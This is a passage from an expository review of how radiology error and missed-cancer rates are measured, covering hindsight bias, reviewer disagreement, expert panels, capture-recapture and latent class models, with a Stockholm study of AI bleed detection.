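The share of the 59 cancers counted as missed also depends on how many reviewers have to agree. Only four (7%) were picked by everyone in both reviews, while 20 (34%) were picked by at least one reviewer in the unmixed review. Reviewers from the unit that first read the mammograms did not appear to differ from outside reviewers. McCann cautions that the insiders knew outsiders were taking part, which may have made them stricter.

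*Influence of review design on percentages of missed interval breast cancers* (Hofvind, Skaane and Vitak, 2005) reports a larger comparison from Norway. Six radiologists reviewed 231 interval cancers, first in blinded readings that also included 117 cancers found at screening and 373 normal cases, and then in informed readings. Reading individually, they classified 46 of the interval cancers as missed in the blinded review and 83 in the informed review. Paired or consensus review changed these numbers only slightly.

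| Review | What the reviewers knew | Interval cancers judged missed |
|---|---|---|
| Moberg, mixed | Some of the women later had cancer | 12–15% |
| Moberg, unmixed | All of the women later had cancer | 25–27% |
| Hofvind, blinded | Some of the women had cancer | 20–23% |
| Hofvind, informed | Which women had cancer, and where | 34–36% |

### Why informed reviewers find more

In Moberg's unmixed review, the reviewers had to find the cancer themselves, but they knew that every woman had developed one. This alone may have led them to take faint signs more seriously. They also had less reason to worry about false alarms. In ordinary screening, a radiologist who calls back too many women frightens healthy people and sends them for unnecessary tests. The review included only cancer patients, so the only possible false alarm was marking the wrong site.

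Reviewers who are told where the cancer was don't have to search for it. In the CT screening study from the previous section, first readers had not identified 70% of the cancers that were visible in retrospect. A reviewer who goes straight to the right part of the lung may still misjudge what she finds there, but she can't overlook it the way those readers did.

Even blinded reviewers usually know they are taking part in a review, so they expect more disease than in the clinic. Radiologists spend longer on each image when they expect many abnormalities, according to *Visual Illusions in Radiology*, and they miss more cancers when cancer is rare. About one in six women in Moberg's mixed set had cancer, as did nearly half in Hofvind's, compared with fewer than 1% in ordinary screening. A blinded review may therefore still exaggerate how many of the cancers another radiologist would have caught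 on a normal working day.

In a 2007 pilot study, Gordon and colleagues slipped 21 old cases unannounced into live screening. Reviewers who knew they were taking part in a review called six of the cases positive more often than the unsuspecting readers did. Houssami and Hunter cite the study as evidence that informed review biases the classification of interval cancers. The study is too small to show how large the bias usually is, but its unsuspecting readers worked under nearly the same conditions as the original radiologists. Few programmes could do this routinely, because someone has to plant the old cases and remove the results before they reach a patient's record.

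### How suspicious is suspicious enough?

The miss rate also depends on how suspicious a finding has to be before it counts as a miss. The Norwegian radiologists gave each mammogram a score from 1 (normal) to 5 (highly suspicious of cancer). Hofvind and colleagues counted 39 of the 231 interval cancers as missed when the threshold was a score of 2 ("probably benign") or higher from at least four of the six radiologists, but only three when the threshold was a score of 4 ("probably malignant") or higher.

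The range in Hofvind and colleagues' study, from 1.3% to 35.9% of cancers missed, combines two separate effects. Compared with individual reviewers who did not know about the cancer, those who did classified 1.8 times as many cancers as missed. Raising the score required for a miss from 2 to 4 cut the number by a factor of 13, with no change in what the reviewers knew.

A later review shows that the cut-off can have a larger effect than hindsight. To-Be 1, the Norwegian trial from the previous section, had not found more cancers with tomosynthesis than with ordinary mammography. In *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening*, Moshina, Gräwingholt and colleagues (2024) investigated whether radiologists' mistakes explained this. Five breast radiologists from outside the trial read 239 of its examinations blind. Of these, 19 came from women who later had interval cancers, 91 from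 women whose cancers were found at the next screening round, and the rest from women with a negative or false positive result.

The table covers the 91 examinations that preceded cancers found in the next round. It shows the share that would count as missed under different rules, all applied to the same blinded readings.

| Readers who have to agree | Score of 2 or higher | Score of 3 or higher |
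|---|---|---|
| At least one of five | 57% | 51% |
| At least two of five | 43% | 29% |
| At least three of five | 27% | 15% |

Moshina and colleagues set the threshold at a score of 2 or more from at least two readers, which gives 43%. Across all 110 examinations that preceded a cancer, the figure was 37%. The same five radiologists then reviewed these 110 examinations together, with the later images and pathology results, and classified only 16% as missed. The informed figure was lower because a miss required an obvious finding at the site of the cancer, whereas the blinded review counted findings that two radiologists thought were probably benign.

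The blinded readings also included women who still had a negative result at the next screening round, which allows a comparison that reviews of cancer patients alone can't provide. At least two of the five radiologists gave a score of 2 or higher to 48% of these women's examinations, so they flagged healthy women at least as often as women who went on to have cancer. The comparison may be slightly unfair, because a flag had to be at the site of the cancer to count for women who developed it, but could be anywhere for healthy women. Even so, a rule that flags almost half of healthy women can't show that a radiologist should have acted on a particular mammogram.

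Moshina and colleagues acknowledge that their rule probably counted too many misses. In Norwegian screening, a score of 2 from either of two readers only sends the case to a discussion, where radiologists decide together whether to call the woman back. The five reviewers also differed widely, with one giving a score of 2 or higher to 16 of the 91 examinations that preceded cancers found in the next screening round, and another to 45. The reviewers came from different countries and may have been used to different scoring systems.

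### What informed review is good for

Informed review can be defended as a way to answer a different but fair question, namely whether the sign was there at all. A blinded reader can overlook a tumour for the same reasons the first reader did, so failing to find it doesn't prove that the image was normal. Someone who knows where the tumour later appeared can better judge whether the old image contained any trace of it.

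Informed review can help a screening programme decide what to fix. If an informed reviewer finds nothing at the site of the cancer, better training or a second reader probably wouldn't have helped, and the programme might need better equipment or more frequent screening. If the cancer is visible, radiologists can study what it looked like at an early stage. McCann considers such reviews useful for teaching, and Hofvind and colleagues recommend both blinded and informed designs for the same reason.

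The defence doesn't justify calling every visible sign a miss. Harvey's study estimated that 75% of the earlier mammograms showed some evidence of cancer, and that another radiologist would have identified it in 41% without being told the outcome. Neither figure is the share that a competent radiologist *should* have reported. Working that out would also require deciding how many healthy women it is acceptable to call back for signs that look the same.

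### Recording a judgement before the outcome is known

Researchers can do both kinds of review if they do the blinded one first. In the To-Be 1 review, the five radiologists recorded their scores before they learned who had cancer, so hindsight couldn't alter those scores. They then used the scores to decide which cases to discuss. If all five had given both breasts a score of 1, Moshina and colleagues classified the examination as a true negative without looking at it again. This applied to 53 of the 110 examinations.

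At least one blinded reader had flagged the remaining 57 as suspicious. With full information, the group classed 18 as missed and 32 as showing minimal signs. It found no sign of the cancer in the other seven, so the blinded readers had presumably flagged something else.

Under this procedure, a cancer counts as missed only if someone noticed something on the examination without knowing the outcome. This is a good safeguard against hindsight, but a tumour that all five radiologists overlooked would count as invisible, even if it was plain to see once someone pointed it out. Because knowing the outcome makes tumours easier to see, an ordinary informed review overcounts misses, while this procedure may undercount them.

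Using judgements that radiologists recorded at the time takes less work. In Norway, two radiologists independently score every screening mammogram, and the programme keeps the scores. *Breast cancer missed at screening; hindsight or mistakes?* (Hovda, Larsen and colleagues, 2023) compared these scores with the verdicts of later informed reviews. The table shows the share of cancers for which at least one original reader gave a score of 2 or higher.

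| Verdict of the informed review | Cancers found at the next screen | Interval cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | 31% | 21% |
| True negative | 10% | 8% |

The informed reviewers' verdicts reflect something that radiologists could see at the time, not just hindsight. The original readers had flagged the cancers that reviewers classed as missed about three times as often as the rest. Reviewers were also more likely to class a cancer as missed if both original readers had flagged the mammogram than if only one had.

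For some of these cancers, at least one reader had flagged the mammogram as suspicious, but either the finding was dismissed in the discussion that followed or further tests did not lead to a diagnosis. Some of these flags may not have been for the cancer, though. The original readers also flagged 8–10% of the mammograms on which informed reviewers could see no sign of it, presumably because of something unrelated.

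In most of the "missed" cases (69% of the cancers found at the next screen and 79% of the interval cancers), both original readers had given a score of 1. We can't tell from the scores whether two radiologists overlooked an obvious tumour or the tumour only seemed obvious later. To separate these explanations, Hovda and colleagues would need new readers who didn't know the outcome.

### Hindsight in court

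Hindsight has more serious consequences for the radiologist when a court is deciding whether a miss was negligent. Schill and colleagues retell a case that Berlin described in 2000, in which a radiologist judged an elderly man's chest X-ray to be normal. A later scan showed a mass, the man died and his family sued. A second radiologist, asked whether the mass had been visible on the first X-ray, could see it, but already knew there was a mass to look for.

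Richard Duszak, a radiologist who has served as an expert witness, demonstrates the problem with a picture from *Where's Waldo?*, a children's book about finding a character hidden in a crowd. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, reports that nobody in his audience found Waldo in the short time the picture was on screen, but everyone found him on the next slide, where he was circled and marked with arrows.

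Juries may also be swayed by how badly the patient was hurt. Brady cites research showing that the results of malpractice suits often depend on how disabled the patient was rather than on whether the doctor was negligent. This differs from hindsight bias, because a jury could correctly judge how hard a tumour was to see and still treat the same miss more harshly if the patient died.

The Wisconsin court decision that Brady quotes was in a disciplinary case rather than a malpractice suit. The state's licensing department accused a Milwaukee radiologist of negligence for missing a fracture on a knee X-ray in 1987 and a colon cancer on a barium enema in 1986. The cancer patient was 38 at the time of the barium enema and died in 1990.

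According to case records published by the Wisconsin Department of Regulation & Licensing, the department's expert witness called the tumour "fairly obvious" and measured the abnormality at about five and a half centimetres. The accused radiologist testified that he needed five to six minutes to find it on the film, even after he learned of the cancer. Both men knew the diagnosis by then, yet they disagreed about how easy the tumour was to see. All the experts admitted that they had missed abnormalities, and according to evidence presented at the hearing, radiologists may miss as many as 20–30% of the colon cancers visible on X-rays.

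The state's Medical Examining Board accepted that an average radiologist should have detected both abnormalities, but it dismissed the case because nothing showed that this radiologist had read the films carelessly. The appeals court upheld the dismissal. In *Department of Regulation & Licensing v. State Medical Examining Board*, Dykman (1997) wrote for the court that "average" and "reasonable" are different standards, since half of all physicians have below-average skill without being negligent.

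If reviewers judge the radiologist's care rather than the result, the exact visibility of the tumour matters less, but they need evidence of how carefully someone read a film years earlier. The board had no direct record of that. It relied partly on a colleague's testimony and on a letter from the head of the radiology department, who said no problems with the radiologist's interpretations had come up in 12 years. The hospital also re-read about 35 randomly chosen cases a month, plus a random sample of one type of examination (30 cases or 5%, whichever was greater). These checks could not show how carefully he had read the two films in question.

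## How far experts agree that an error occurred

In the Wisconsin case, experts who knew the diagnosis still disagreed about how easy the tumour was to see. In *Interrater agreement in the evaluation of discrepant imaging findings*, Bender, Linnau and colleagues (2012) measured how much reviewers disagree when they score the same cases. They took 25 discrepancies from their quality assurance database, removed the original reports and the radiologists' names, and asked 21 subspecialist radiologists to score each one on the RADPEER scale. Each case came with the reason for the scan and a description of the discrepancy, so the reviewers didn't have to find it themselves.

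The reviewers agreed barely more often than expected by chance, with a kappa of 0.11. Bender and colleagues then put scores of 3 and 4, which called for further review on the older scale, in one class and all other scores in another. Kappa rose only to 0.20. If half the scores fell in each class, two reviewers would agree on about 60% of cases at that kappa, compared with 50% by chance. Whether a report went to a committee therefore depended heavily on which colleague reviewed it.

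In 20 of the 25 cases, the 21 reviewers were not unanimous about whether there was a discrepancy. This count may overstate their disagreement, because one dissenter is enough to break unanimity. If each reviewer had a 7% chance of dissenting on any case, at least one would dissent in nearly 80% of cases. The kappa values are stronger evidence of disagreement, but all 25 cases were known discrepancies, and kappa tends to be low when cases resemble one another. The reviewers would probably have agreed more often on an ordinary batch in which most reports were plainly fine.

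In Britain, *Interrater variation in scoring radiological discrepancies* (Mucci and colleagues, 2013) also found poor agreement. Since 2020, the Royal College of Radiologists has advised against scoring suspected errors at departments' learning meetings, mainly because it considers scoring judgemental and no help to learning. Its 2026 draft would bar meetings from ever assigning error scores or levels of discrepancy. It would still let them classify a case as an error or a discrepancy, which takes much the same judgement as choosing between a RADPEER 3 and a 2.

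Agreement isn't always this poor. *Second-Opinion Subspecialty Consultations in Musculoskeletal Radiology* covers 2,326 examinations from outside institutions, and the consultants who scored discrepancies reached a kappa of 0.93. In *Subspecialty Second-Opinion in Multiple Myeloma CT*, two radiologists scored the differences between standard reports and specialist re-readings of 70 cases, with a kappa of 0.67. The reviewers in both studies worked in one narrow field and saw a full range of cases, including many with no discrepancy. They also seem to have graded how much a difference mattered, without having to decide whether the first radiologist should have known better.

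### The panel that defines the truth

Expert disagreement also affects studies that use a panel as the reference standard, because the panel has to decide what the images show before anyone can count misses. In *The Lung Image Database Consortium (LIDC)*, Armato, McNitt-Gray and colleagues (2007) report on the first 30 CT scans in a public collection that five American institutions were building for developing nodule-detection software. Four thoracic radiologists, each with at least 15 years' experience, read every scan independently. Of the 71 spots that at least one radiologist marked as a nodule of 3 mm or more, all four marked only 24 (34%).

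Each radiologist then looked again, this time seeing the others' anonymous marks, and could keep, add or delete marks. This left 59 nodules, 27 of them (46%) marked by all four radiologists.

The rise from 34% to 46% overstates how much the radiologists converged. Only three more nodules were marked unanimously, while 12 that a single radiologist had marked dropped out of the total. The number marked by at least two radiologists was 42 both times. For 29 lesions of various types, the only radiologist who had marked the lesion withdrew the mark after seeing that nobody else had made one, while at least one colleague adopted the mark after seeing it.

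Someone testing a detection program on these scans could use either the 27 unanimous nodules or all 59 as the truth. A program that found only the 27 would miss 0% of the unanimous nodules and 54% of the full list.

*Assessment of Radiologist Performance in the Detection of Lung Nodules* (Armato and colleagues, 2009) shows the same effect with human readers. Four thoracic radiologists read 25 CT scans. The researchers then formed panels of two or three of them and used each panel's nodules to judge the radiologists who were not on it. The same scans contained from 15 to 89 "true" nodules, depending on how the researchers put the panel together. The radiologists' average miss rate ranged from 17% to 49%, and their average false alarms from 0.33 to 1.39 per scan, even though their readings were the same throughout. A miss rate based on an expert panel is therefore hard to interpret without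 knowing who was on the panel and how many of them had to agree.

### What reviewers disagree about

Two reviewers who score a possible missed lung nodule differently may disagree about whether the spot is a nodule, whether it mattered to the patient, or whether a competent radiologist should have reported it. More evidence would settle only some of these disputes.

A biopsy, a better scan or a few months of follow-up can often show whether something was there. In the musculoskeletal study, pathology reports established the diagnosis in 407 examinations with serious discrepancies. The specialist's second opinion was correct in 334 (82%) and wrong in the other 73. But doctors don't biopsy most small lung nodules, so the dispute over many of them will never have such a clear answer.

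It is harder to establish whether a finding mattered. Follow-up shows what happened to one patient, but a nodule that proved harmless may still have deserved another scan when it first appeared, because some similar-looking nodules are cancers. Reviewers can estimate that risk from data on many similar patients, but even when they agree on the estimate, they can still disagree about how large a risk justifies the cost and worry of another scan.

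Even when the final diagnosis is certain, it may be unclear whether a doctor should have made it sooner. Zwaan and Singh describe a case that a panel of 21 experts discussed in 2013. A 48-year-old woman came to an emergency department with abdominal pain. The doctor considered a bowel obstruction but suggested that she first try a constipation medicine, which would spare her a CT scan, and return if it didn't work. She came back the next day, and a CT scan showed an obstruction from a hernia that needed surgery. The experts thought that whether the delay was an error depended on how likely an obstruction had seemed on the first day and how urgently it would have needed treatment. Both are hard to judge fairly once the outcome is known.

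In radiology, a blinded review can count how many readers report a finding, so that a reviewer doesn't have to guess what colleagues would have seen. Someone still has to decide how many readers must report the finding before missing it counts as an error. Under the Royal College's 2020 majority test, missing a finding would be an error if 11 out of 20 readers reported it, but not if 9 did. With so few readers, chance alone could determine whether a finding gets a majority, and a department could just as reasonably require 90%.

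### Voting, discussion and stricter definitions

*Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (Duggan, Reicher and colleagues, 2021), a study funded by Google, compared several ways of combining experts' opinions. Two separate panels of three radiologists each looked for six findings on 1,100 chest X-rays from five Indian hospitals. Panel members first read each image alone. Where they disagreed, they exchanged anonymous comments online for up to two rounds, and a majority vote settled any remaining disagreements.

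People who discuss a case usually move closer to agreement, so agreement within a panel is a weak test. Duggan and colleagues instead measured whether the two panels, which had no contact, reached the same answer. The table gives their results as Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa.

| Finding | Single readers | Majority vote | Present if any one of three reports it | After discussion |
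|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung) | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

The best way to settle a disagreement depended on why the radiologists disagreed. They disagreed about fractures because some readers hadn't noticed them, and those readers almost always accepted a fracture once a colleague pointed it out. Counting a fracture as present if any reader reported it therefore worked as well as discussion and took far less time. A majority vote would have discarded a fracture that only one of the three readers had spotted.

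For oedema, radiologists mostly disagreed about how much fluid was enough to count, and discussion helped more than either kind of vote. For nodules, discussion produced slightly less agreement between the panels than a majority vote. This was because one panel was more likely to settle on a hedged answer, which counted as present, when the other called the nodule absent.

The panels resolved 88% of their internal disagreements within two rounds. Even after discussion, though, the second panel reported oedema, nodules and airspace opacity more often than the first, each in 50 to 66 more images. That is about 5–6% of the set, at least as large as the usual error rate in everyday practice, although the researchers had deliberately included many abnormal films. If a department had only one panel and its experts agreed, it would have no reason to suspect that another panel would decide differently.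 Duggan and colleagues had no CT scans to show which panel was right.

Radiologists still disagreed when studies used stricter definitions. Duggan and colleagues counted only oedema that was at least moderate, because radiologists in early data for the study had often disagreed about whether an X-ray showed mild oedema or none. Agreement between single readers was still only 0.23. The lung nodule study used a fixed size limit of 3 mm, and its radiologists disagreed too. When Armato and colleagues ignored the limit and combined larger and smaller nodules, the share with complete agreement fell, so the radiologists must have disagreed about more than size.

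Definitions of error work better when they rely on facts that anyone can check instead of judgement. Zwaan and Singh give the example of counting an error whenever a patient newly diagnosed with lung cancer had no follow-up within seven days of an imaging report that suggested cancer. Two reviewers with the same records should nearly always agree on this. But the rule covers only what doctors did after a suspicious report, so reviewers can't use it to find tumours that the radiologist didn't report.

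Zwaan and Singh also suggest that reviewers record how sure they are that an error occurred, for instance on a six-point scale from virtually no evidence to virtually certain. Reviewers might disagree just as much, but a department could then report near-certain errors separately from uncertain ones.

### A statistical model of the reviewers

*Improving the Reliability of Peer Review Without a Gold Standard* (2023) proposes estimating how often reviewers make mistakes and using that estimate to correct the error rate. The method, called the Bayesian Inter-Reviewer Agreement Rate (BIRAR), applies to findings that radiologists can grade, such as whether a knee ligament is intact (grade 0), partly torn (grade 1) or completely torn (grade 2).

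A department first has several reviewers read the same set of examinations, 300 in the main simulation. A statistical model can then use the pattern of their agreement and disagreement to estimate how common each true grade is and how often radiologists mistake one grade for another, even if nobody knows the true grades. For example, reviewers might nearly always agree about some ligaments but often split between a partial and a complete tear on others.

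Every other examination in the audit then needs only one reviewer. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the true grade is *s* when the first radiologist reported grade *o* and the reviewer chose grade *r*:

P(s | o, r) = P(o | s) × P(r | s) × P(s) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all possible grades)

Suppose the first radiologist reports an intact ligament and the reviewer sees a partial tear. The table shows the calculation with the method's example figures.

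| True grade | Share of patients | Chance the first radiologist reports 0 | Chance the reviewer reports 1 | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (intact) | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.032 | 41% |
| 1 (partial tear) | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.042 | 54% |
| 2 (complete tear) | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.004 | 5% |

An ordinary audit would count this disagreement as one error, but BIRAR counts it as 0.59 of an error because there is a 41% chance that the first radiologist was right. BIRAR also adds a small fraction when the two agree, because there is still a 3% chance of a tear when both report an intact ligament. Adding up these fractions gives the estimated error rate.

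In simulations with a true error rate of 17%, treating every disagreement with a single reviewer as an error overstated the rate by about nine percentage points. Majority votes among three reviewers overstated it by about three points, and BIRAR's estimate was within one point of the true rate. The majority-vote calculation left out examinations without a majority, which are probably among the hardest. BIRAR's developers have ties to Covera Health, which has a patent pending on the method, and they tested it only on simulated radiologists.

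The basic model assumes that all reviewers have the same pattern of mistakes, although a department could estimate a separate pattern for each. The assumption may not matter much, because the estimate was still close in a simulation where reviewers had error rates of 13%, 17% and 22%.

A shared convention is more of a problem, because if every radiologist in a department calls slight tears normal, the model will treat those ligaments as intact. The method also cannot determine whether a reasonable colleague would have caught a particular tear, because it estimates only the true grade.

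The formula also multiplies the two radiologists' probabilities together, which is correct only if their mistakes are independent for a given true grade. But some tears are much harder to see than others, and a reviewer who has read the first report may repeat its mistake. Two radiologists would then agree on a wrong grade more often than the formula assumes, and the estimated error rate would be too low. The simulated radiologists made their mistakes independently, so the simulations can't be used to estimate how large this underestimate would be with real radiologists.

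## Estimating the misses that both readers share

If two radiologists overlook the same tumour, comparing their reports won't reveal the error. Researchers can try to estimate the number of these shared misses from the findings that the readers did report. They use capture-recapture, a method that *Capture-recapture methods in epidemiology* traces to animal ecology. A biologist catches some fish, marks them and puts them back. If half the fish in her next catch are marked, she has probably marked about half the fish in the lake. Epidemiologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many patients are missing from incomplete records, as in *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020*.

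With two radiologists, each reading takes the place of a catch. Suppose each reader finds 80 nodules in the same set of scans, and 64 of these are the same nodules. The second reader has found 64 of the first reader's 80, or 80%. If she also finds 80% of all the nodules there are, her own 80 must come from a total of 100. In general, if the readers find n₁ and n₂ items and have m in common,

total ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

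The readers found 96 different nodules between them (80 + 80 − 64), so about four remain that both missed. The Belgian study uses Chapman's version of the formula, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1, which gives almost the same answer here and still works if the readers found none of the same nodules.

*Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017), which is about inspectors rather than radiologists, notes that the method needs only three totals: the number of defects that only the first inspector found, the number that only the second found, and the number that both found. A radiology department could collect the same three totals for findings over a year of double reading.

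But the formula only works under certain conditions. *Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury*, a French hospital study, lists several, including that every case is real and that the two sources are independent. Radiologists' findings often don't meet the first condition. Suppose each reader in the example also reports five nodules that don't exist, none of them reported by the other reader. Each now has 85 findings, still with 64 in common, and the formula gives 113 nodules instead of 100. Someone therefore has to check that the reported findings are real before counting them.

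In an early use in breast screening, Goldberg and Wittes avoided this problem by assuming that there were no false positives. *Estimation of test error rates, disease prevalence and relative risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) describes how they combined the results of mammography and physical examination to estimate how many cancers existed among the women screened.

### Findings that are hard for everyone

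Assuming independence is a bigger problem. Two radiologists who never see each other's reports may still miss the same findings because those findings are hard to see. Suppose that 80 of the 100 nodules are easy to see and 20 are hard, and that each reader finds 95% of the easy ones but only 20% of the hard ones.

| | Easy nodules | Hard nodules | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 80 | 20 | 100 |
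| Found by each reader | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Found by both | 72.2 | 0.8 | 73 |
| Missed by both | 0.2 | 12.8 | 13 |

Each reader still finds 80 nodules, but they now have 73 in common. The formula estimates a total of 80 × 80 / 73, or 87.7. Since the readers found 87 different nodules between them, this implies that both missed less than one nodule, but they actually both missed 13. The readers look reliable because they often agree, but they agree mostly about the easy nodules. A third reader of the same kind would find fewer than three of the 13.

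A researcher could try to separate easy findings from hard ones, for example by sorting nodules by size. If this worked, the formula would give the right answer for each group. But in the eye-tracking experiment on early lung cancer described earlier, a nodule's physical conspicuousness poorly predicted how well readers did, so sorting by appearance would probably remove only some of the dependence.

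Readers also become dependent if the second sees the first's report and repeats its omissions. If the second reader instead looks only for findings the first did not report, the two will have few findings in common and the formula will overestimate the total. Walter and Irwig expect errors to be positively correlated more often than not, since clinicians with similar training are likely to misjudge the same patients. With overcalls removed, the capture-recapture estimate is therefore best treated as a minimum.

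Breast screening offers a way to test this, because some of the cancers that both readers missed come to light later. In Norway, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. *Screening-detected breast cancers* reports that 1,326 of 5,611 cancers found at screening came from mammograms on which the two readers disagreed about whether the result was positive. They agreed on the other 4,285. The capture-recapture formula can be rearranged to give the shared misses directly:

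shared misses ≈ (found only by reader 1) × (found only by reader 2) / (found by both)

This is largest if each reader alone found half of the 1,326, and even then it comes to only about 103.

The same programme had about 1,800 interval cancers over the period. Many were not visible at the last screen, but in Hovda and colleagues' later reviews of Norwegian screening, 24% of interval cancers were obvious on the previous mammogram, and both original readers had given the lowest score to 79% of those. If these proportions applied here, about 340 interval cancers were shared misses. Informed reviewers call too many cancers missed, so it is fair to divide this number by 1.8, the ratio between informed and blinded reviewers in Hofvind and colleagues' comparison. The result, about 190, is still nearly twice the formula's maximum, and it excludes shared misses that radiologists found at the next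 screening round.

Researchers can also search for shared misses directly by reviewing earlier images that two readers both reported as normal. For *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, two experienced radiologists reviewed the earlier mammograms from 729 breast cancer cases. Two screening readers had reported all of these mammograms as normal. This method works even if the two readers' judgments aren't independent, but researchers must wait for the cancers to appear.

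### Head scans in Stockholm

A different kind of reader, such as an AI program, can reveal shared misses sooner. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026) studied 3,902 emergency head CTs from a Stockholm hospital. An on-call radiologist, usually a trainee, had read each scan first, and a board-certified radiologist had read it again within a few days. The researchers later ran three commercial AI programs on the scans to look for bleeding inside the skull.

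Both radiologists and all three programs classified 3,517 scans as negative. A radiologist examined the other 385, with a neuroradiologist settling any remaining doubts, and confirmed bleeding in 176. The first readers had missed 24 of these, and the second readers had missed eight, all of which the first readers had also missed.

All eight of the second readers' misses were among the first readers' 24. If the two readings were independent, we would expect about one shared miss (24 × 8 / 176), and the chance of all eight being shared would be far below one in a million. Difficulty must explain some of the overlap, since most of the bleeds that radiologists missed were very small, shallow collections over the top of the brain. The second readers may also have seen the first reports, which would have helped them find all 152 of the bleeds that the first readers had found.

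Without the AI programs, the hospital would have known of 168 bleeds, and the capture-recapture formula would have given the same total, 152 × 168 / 152 = 168. It would have implied that there were no shared misses at all. The miss rates would have looked better too:

| | Two human readings alone | With the AI finds added |
|---|---|---|
| First readers | 16 of 168 (9.5%) | 24 of 176 (13.6%) |
| Second readers | 0 of 168 (0%) | 8 of 176 (4.5%) |

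Even the higher figures are minimums, because nobody re-examined the 3,517 scans that everyone had called negative. Järlevi and colleagues acknowledge this but think the risk of a clinically significant bleed in those scans is probably minimal.

That depends partly on whether the AI programs overlook the same bleeds as radiologists do. Järlevi and colleagues emphasise that their errors often do not overlap, and the best program, Aidoc, did find 17 of the 24 bleeds that the first readers had missed. But it was also much more likely to miss a bleed if a radiologist had missed it:

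| Bleeds | Number | Missed by Aidoc |
|---|---|---|
| Found by both readers | 152 | 10 (7%) |
| Found only by the second reader | 16 | 5 (31%) |
| Missed by both readers | 8 | 2 (25%) |

The 25% in the last row is probably too low, since a bleed that both readers and all three programs missed would not be in the table.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how many bleeds remain undetected. Aidoc found 11 of the 16 bleeds that only the second reader had reported, or 69%. If it also found 69% of the bleeds that both readers missed, the six it found would imply about nine such bleeds in total, one more than the eight already known. But bleeds that two radiologists have missed are probably harder to detect than those that one has missed. If Aidoc found only a third of them, the total would be 18, and ten would remain undetected among the 3,517 negative scans.

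A random sample of the negative scans could test this, but it would have to be large. If there were ten hidden bleeds, a sample of 350 scans would contain one on average, and the reader checking the sample might miss it as well. This difficulty is common in screening because doctors usually investigate only people who test positive. Böhning and Patilea (2008), in *A capture-recapture approach for screening using two diagnostic tests*, consider how to estimate the total number of cases when the true diagnosis is known only for those people. With readings as dependent as those in Stockholm, any such estimate relies heavily on the researcher's assumptions about the cases nobody flagged.

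### Three readers and no reference standard

Latent class models, which include the BIRAR method from the previous section, account for overcalls as well as misses. They estimate the disease rate and each reader's miss and false alarm rates from the pattern of readings alone.

The models usually need at least three readers. With two readers, there are five unknowns: the share of patients with the disease, and each reader's miss rate and false alarm rate. The two readers' answers can combine in four ways (both positive, both negative, or either reader alone positive), which gives only three independent counts once the total number of patients is fixed. With three readers, there are seven unknowns and seven independent counts, so a solution is possible.

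Walter and Irwig give an example from asbestos mines and mills. Three experienced readers independently checked the chest X-rays of 1,692 men for thickening of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. All three saw it in 34 men, exactly two in 42, only one in 103 and none in 1,513.

| | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate, taking the majority as the truth | 14% | 25% | 16% |
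| Miss rate, latent class model | 24% | 36% | 25% |

The majority rule counts 76 men as having thickening, while the model estimates about 91. As with Yerushalmy's tuberculosis films, the majority rule leaves out abnormalities that most readers missed. Under the model, some of the 103 men flagged by a single reader may have had thickening. The model's estimates are imprecise, however. Reader 1's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 45%.

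The same data show that overcalls can badly distort the simple formula's estimates. Capture-recapture, applied to each pair of readers, gives totals of 141, 219 and 222 men with thickening. The latent class model's total is lower, at 91, because it treats as false alarms many of the findings that only one reader reported.

Like the simple formula, the basic latent class model assumes that readers err independently among patients with the same true condition. It estimates that only about two of the 91 men were missed by all three readers. If some men had thickening so slight that anyone would struggle to see it, the real number would be higher, and so would each reader's miss rate.

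Dependence between readers can also make one of them look less accurate than they are. Reader 2 has the highest miss rate in the table, but Walter and Irwig point out that Readers 1 and 3 may simply have made the same mistakes. The model would then treat their agreement as evidence of accuracy and Reader 2's differing opinions as errors. With only three readers, no data are left over to check this. A fourth reader would make a check possible, although the check might not detect modest dependence.

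*Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* notes that independence often fails in medical testing, for example when every test works better on severe disease. Statisticians have therefore built models that allow for dependence. According to *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, some add terms for particular combinations of results, and others include an unobserved characteristic of each patient, which could represent how visible the disease is.

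It is difficult to know which model to use. *Latent Class Analysis*, a review for researchers studying the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that different models gave substantially different estimates of sensitivity and prevalence. With ten or fewer tests, the data usually could not show which form of dependence was present. Few radiology departments could arrange even ten readings of every scan. The review discusses the more practical remedy of establishing the true diagnosis for some patients and using those cases to anchor the model.

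An imperfect model can still be worth using. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* reports simulations in which wrongly assuming independence biased the results, but much less than treating one imperfect test as the truth. A department makes this second mistake when it counts every disagreement with a senior radiologist as an error.

### Correcting for the reviewer's mistakes

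In most audits a single reviewer checks each report and either passes it or flags an error. The reviewer misses some errors, which lowers the measured error rate, and wrongly flags some sound reports, which raises it, and these effects rarely cancel out.

Suppose 4% of reports contain an error, and the reviewer flags 60% of the faulty reports and 3% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 reports, she flags 24 of the 40 faulty ones and about 29 of the 960 sound ones. The audit shows an error rate of 5.3%, and more than half of the flags are false because there are so many more sound reports than faulty ones.

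Rogan and Gladen showed how to reverse this calculation in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). Let *p* be the true error rate, *s* the share of faulty reports that the reviewer catches and *f* the share of sound reports that she wrongly flags. The share she flags in total, *q*, is

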